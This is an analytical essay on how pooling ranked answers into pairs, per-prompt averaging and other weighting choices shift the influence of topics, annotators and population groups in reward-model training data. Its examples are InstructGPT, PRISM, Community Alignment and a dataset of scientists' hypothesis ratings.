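Pooling pairs favours a topic only if its prompts supply more pairs than other prompts do. It also favours annotators who rank longer lists or declare fewer ties. Finding out who gains requires counting the remaining pairs for each topic and each annotator. The published InstructGPT tables don't give these counts, but they contain enough information to work out limits on them.

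### How far pooling could have shifted InstructGPT's topics

Contractors sorted the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data into ten types. Ouyang and colleagues report that 45.6% asked for generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, and 12.4% were open questions. In a second set of labels, which covers sensitive features of the training prompts, 7.7% of prompts requested opinionated content and 1.1% a moral judgment.

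The paper doesn't report K by topic. Generation's share of the pairs would be smallest if every generation prompt had four answers and every other prompt had nine:

(0.456 × 6) / (0.456 × 6 + 0.544 × 36) = 12%

It would be largest in the opposite case, at 83%. The same calculation gives limits for other kinds of prompt, if there are no ties:

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Lowest possible share of pairs | Highest possible share of pairs |
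|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Open questions | 12.4% | 2% | 46% |
| Requests for opinionated content | 7.7% | 1% | 33% |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 0.7% | 21% |
| Requests for a moral judgment | 1.1% | 0.2% | 6% |

These limits are hypothetical because InstructGPT averaged the loss within each prompt, which should have kept its topics at roughly the shares in the second column. The extremes are also unrealistic, because they require K to depend entirely on the topic. If generation prompts had seven answers and all others had six, generation's share of the pairs would be 54%. If generation prompts had six and all others had seven, it would be 37%. If K were unrelated to topic, the share would stay close to 45.6%.

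The number of answers collected per prompt may depend on the type of task, but there are reasons to expect effects in both directions. Summarization prompts averaged 424 tokens, compared with 89 for open questions. An annotator reads a prompt only once, however many answers it has, so a long prompt is a reason to collect more answers. Long answers are a reason to collect fewer, because the annotator has to read each one.

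Ties could shift weight between topics even if K were the same for every topic. One of the paper's sample prompts asks who built the Statue of Liberty. If six of nine answers to it were equally correct and the other three equally wrong, only 18 of the 36 pairs would remain after ties were dropped. Nine short stories would rarely produce so many ties, so dropping ties probably shifts weight from factual questions towards creative writing when pairs are pooled.

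The number of prompts per topic varies much more than K can. InstructGPT's data had 24 times as many generation prompts as extraction prompts (45.6% against 1.9%), while the longest rankings had six times as many pairs as the shortest. Per-prompt averaging removes the imbalance due to ranking length but not the imbalance between topics.

### The people behind InstructGPT's prompts and rankings

Even under per-prompt averaging, people who supply more prompts get more weight. Ouyang and colleagues collected prompts from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and kept at most 200 from each. The average customer contributed 5.35 prompts to the reward model's training set, which implies about 5,000 customers. A customer with 200 prompts would have 37 times the weight of the average customer and 200 times that of a customer with one prompt. Pooling could raise the second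 ratio to 1,200 if the first customer's prompts all had nine answers and the other customer's had four.

Annotators wrote a fifth of the training prompts. The team had about 40 people, so each wrote about 166 prompts on average, 31 times as many as the average customer.

The same team did the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues selected its members partly for agreeing with the researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers. People screened out because their tastes differed too much from the researchers' had no weight, whatever the loss function. Under their instructions, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. These priorities affected how they ranked answers to every prompt, however many answers were in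 the list.

We know little about who these annotators were. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. The survey shows that the team was young and international, but not whose preferences had the most weight, because about half of the team didn't respond and nobody can link the anonymous answers to rankings. A nationality that made up 22% of respondents may have supplied far more or far less than 22% of the pairs.

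A second test better shows how much the choice of annotators mattered. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the preferences of the left-out annotators with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose rankings were in the training data.

Leaving a group out reduces its weight to zero, a bigger change than dividing it by six, yet the group lost only 2.8 points. So shifting weight among this team's annotators probably made little difference on average.

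That average could hide larger effects. All five groups had passed the same screening for agreement with the researchers, and random groups mix people whose tastes differ. Rare topics also have little effect on the average. If the model's accuracy on requests for a moral judgment fell from 72% to chance (50%), its overall accuracy would fall by about a quarter of a point, which is less than the 0.9-point margin of error on the 69.6% figure.

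Ouyang and colleagues also hired separate annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better.

### Rankings that get shorter during a conversation

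PRISM is a public dataset in which K varies systematically. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people living in 38 countries, and 1,396 of them had conversations with language models. On the first turn, up to four different models answered, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers on every later turn.

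A first turn with four answers supplies six pairs, and a later turn supplies one. The dataset has 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored answers. If every later turn had two answers, the first turns had 3.75 on average, because the researchers dropped models that failed or took more than 30 seconds. Leaving ties aside, this gives the following shares:

| Counted by | First turns | Later turns |
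|---|---|---|
| Turn | 29% | 71% |
| Scored answer | 44% | 56% |
| Pair | 69% | 31% |

Pooling would therefore more than double the weight of first turns. This affects what a reward model has to learn, because annotators compare answers from different language models on first turns but two answers from the same model on later turns. Kirk and colleagues found that answers on later turns were more alike and had closer scores. A developer who treated near-equal scores as ties would lose more pairs from later turns, which would further increase the first turns' share.

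Per-prompt averaging can make the weights of conversations less equal. A two-turn conversation supplies 6 + 1 = 7 pairs and a ten-turn conversation supplies 6 + 9 = 15, so pooling gives the longer one about twice the weight. If each turn counts as one prompt, averaging gives it five times the weight. Whether pooling or averaging is fairer to people who keep their conversations short therefore depends on whether the averaging is done per turn or per conversation.

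Kirk and colleagues kept participants' contributions fairly even by asking each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two related to their values and two on a controversial subject. They grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the US asked about abortion more than those from any other region. Giving a topic more weight therefore also gives more weight to the people who tend to raise it. The link between topic and background is only partial, since every topic included prompts from people of varied backgrounds.

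Recruitment caused larger imbalances. About 48% of the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers wanted samples that matched the census in those two countries. About 65% of participants were white, and 99% of the text is in English. Weighting pairs differently cannot add the views of people who speak no English. But the public files link every score to a participant, so a developer can count pairs by person, country or topic before choosing weights.

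### Datasets with the same number of answers to every prompt

When every prompt has the same number of answers, as in Nectar (seven) and the LiPO experiment on OpenAssistant (three), the number of pairs per prompt can differ only because of ties. Other imbalances in the data don't come from the conversion to pairs. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAssistant as predominantly English and Spanish, with an unrepresentative set of annotators.

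HH-RLHF, which has one pair per prompt, is an even clearer case. Kirk and colleagues note that 28 people gave more than 80% of the feedback in the project behind it. The dataset doesn't identify who made each comparison, so a developer can't correct for this by giving each person equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Community Alignment, to represent a wider range of preferences. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the choices concern non-English text. Annotators picked the best of four answers. Pairing the chosen answer with each of the others gives three pairs per choice, or about 700,000 in total.

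In this dataset, the number of choices per person varies more than any feature of the pairs. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249, nearly ten times as many. Neither pooling nor per-prompt averaging changes that ratio much.

The word "prompt" is also ambiguous in Community Alignment, where at least ten people judged the same set of answers for each of 2,582 prompts. If the program averages over everything with the same prompt text, each person's choice on a shared prompt has at most a tenth of the weight of a choice on a prompt that only one person judged. If it treats each person's choice separately, all choices have the same weight, but each shared prompt counts at least ten times as much as a prompt that only one person judged. Most preference datasets have one ranking per prompt, so both methods give the same weights.

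Topics can also lose weight before anyone compares answers. For the prompts written in advance, the researchers told a language model to avoid subjects including politics, physical and mental health, misinformation, and human and civil rights. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss things related to their values. The dataset's coverage of politics therefore depends heavily on which annotators chose to bring it up.

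The choice of unit matters more when datasets are merged. If a developer combined Community Alignment with PRISM, Community Alignment would supply about 92% of the pairs, 90% of the turns and 72% of the people. Changing the unit from pairs to turns would barely change PRISM's share, but changing it from turns to people would nearly triple that share, from 10% to 28%.

### Scientists rating hypotheses in their own fields

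Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave each researcher five AI-generated hypotheses based on that researcher's own papers and asked them to rate each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. After quality checks, the dataset had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Five hypotheses form ten pairs, but the researchers trained their reward model on only four: the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. When they used all ten, the model reached about 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new comparisons. InstructGPT's developers had the same problem earlier and solved it by grouping pairs instead of discarding them.

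The meaning of "consecutive" isn't entirely clear in the paper. If the hypotheses were ordered by rating, these are the adjacent pairs that distort scores under the Plackett-Luce model. If the order was unrelated to the ratings, the selection adds no such bias, but four pairs don't always determine the other six. For example, if the first and third hypotheses both beat the second, we don't know which of those two is better.

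Every scientist could supply at most four pairs on each quality, so K can't favour anyone, but the researchers' decision to drop ties can. A scientist who used all nine scores equally often and at random would tie on 11% of pairs and supply 3.6 usable ones on average, while one who used only three scores in the same way would tie on 33% and supply 2.7. Dropping ties therefore favours people who spread their ratings widely. It would also reduce the influence of many AI annotators, since Bao and colleagues found that language models tended to give nearly every hypothesis a similar, moderately high score.

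Fields differed far more than individuals. Biology supplied 68% of the papers and chemistry 3%, a ratio of about 23 to 1. To see whether fields have different standards, the researchers compared one model trained on all fields with separate models for each. The table gives accuracy on new pairs:

| Field | Share of papers | Novelty, all fields | Novelty, own field only | Feasibility, all fields | Feasibility, own field only |
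|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 68% | 63% | 69% | 57% | 62% |
| Medicine | 20% | 62% | 67% | 66% | 60% |
| Social science | 9% | 63% | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| Chemistry | 3% | 63% | 60% | 59% | 48% |

Training on one field gives all the others a weight of zero. This improved results for biology on both measures, even though the model had less data, which suggests that the shared model was a compromise between fields. It worsened results for chemistry on both, probably because chemistry had too little data to train a model on its own.

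The shared model was least accurate about feasibility in biology, the field with the most papers, and most accurate in medicine, so a large share of the data did not guarantee a good fit. Scientists in some fields may judge feasibility more consistently. The shares in the table are only a guide to the training data, because they describe the papers collected rather than the pairs kept for training.

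### Changing whose preferences count

Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of people who rate language models affects everyone else. They drew random groups from PRISM's US and UK samples, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the wider population. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a whole national sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

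Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that the population rated lower. In the US sample, groups of men tended to make worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of white participants seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but their choices were worse for participants who weren't white. An average over everyone would not have shown that loss. No model could satisfy most people, since even the most popular one in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the answers shown.

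This is strong evidence that it matters whom developers ask, but weaker evidence about pair weights, because each group chose between finished models and everyone outside it had no say. A sixfold difference in weight is a milder change than excluding people entirely, and a reward model can learn to treat prompts differently.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a different choice, which answers people compare. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from prioritizing economic and physical security to prioritizing self-expression. When language models wrote four answers independently, an average of 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure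 rose to 60%.

They then used DPO to train Llama models towards each set of values, with an AI judge picking the preferred answers. Every prompt had four answers and supplied three pairs, so all prompts had equal weight. With independently written answers, the smaller model's responses after training were more traditional than its original ones 49% of the time, no better than chance. With the diverse answers, the figure was 81%. The same judge labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so human evaluators may have produced somewhat different figures. But the comparison shows that a model can't learn a preference through weighting if annotators couldn't express that preference by choosing between the answers.

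None of these experiments both changed only the pairs' weights and measured a model's values by topic or by group of people. Driss and colleagues changed only the weights, but their targets were science, mathematics and programming. The experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness reweighted a whole kind of comparison and didn't separate the annotators into groups.

### Equal weight for pairs, prompts, people or groups

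Suppose ten experienced annotators each rank nine answers to 20 prompts, and 40 new annotators each rank four answers to five prompts. Both groups cover 200 prompts. When a cautious answer meets a direct one, the experienced annotators prefer the cautious answer 70% of the time and the new ones 30% of the time. Suppose also that 35% of the model's users share the experienced annotators' view. If such comparisons are equally common in both groups' rankings, the result depends on the unit:

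| What counts equally | Weight of the experienced annotators | Average win rate of cautious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair | 86% | 64% |
| Each prompt | 50% | 50% |
| Each annotator | 20% | 38% |
| Each user | 35% | 44% |

No statistical test can identify the right row, because each row's weighting serves a different purpose. Counting pairs equally makes sense if annotators are interchangeable and every pair is independent evidence. Disagreement between annotators undermines the first assumption, and correlations within a ranking weaken the second. Counting prompts equally suits a developer who wants the model to do well on the average request, but it gives more influence to people who send many requests.

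Giving each person equal weight has a more democratic justification, and it stops a few prolific annotators from dominating. It also makes estimates less precise. If half the annotators rank ten prompts and the other half rank 100, equal weight per person makes every 110 rankings about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones, assuming all rankings are independent and equally reliable. The loss of precision is smaller if each person's rankings reflect the same personal tastes, because the hundredth ranking then adds little information to the first ten.

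Annotators and users may also be different people, as they were for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. Weighting each contractor equally would not have added customers' preferences to the data.

Weighting by population group can correct for uneven recruitment, but someone has to choose the groups and the population. Kirk and colleagues matched their US and UK samples to the census. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, though recruitment problems left their sample far from that target. Matching users rather than the census leaves out people who never use AI but whom it may still affect.

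Weighting regions equally can also give a few people a lot of influence. PRISM has 338 participants born in the United States and 50 born in the Middle East, 47 of them in Israel. If both regions had equal weight, each person from the Middle East would count 6.8 times as much as each American, which is a larger gap in weight than the one between InstructGPT's longest and shortest rankings. The views of 47 Israelis would also represent almost the entire Middle East.

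Another approach protects whichever group the model serves worst. Group-robust training raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, and *max-min* methods choose the model whose worst-off group does best. In the example above, pooling the pairs would give a reward model with a single score for caution an average loss of 0.62 for the experienced annotators and 0.85 for the new ones. A max-min rule would make the model score cautious and direct answers equally, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups, however many people or pairs each had.

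The max-min rule protects minorities, but it can also let a careless group override everyone else. Suppose a few annotators choose at random and everyone else prefers cautious answers 70% of the time. The random group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model is indifferent, and any preference for caution raises it. The max-min rule would therefore keep the model indifferent, whatever the other annotators prefer. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group reduces the problem, because it discounts the loss that random choices make unavoidable. The developer still has to define the groups, and the rule doesn't protect a minority that nobody has identified.
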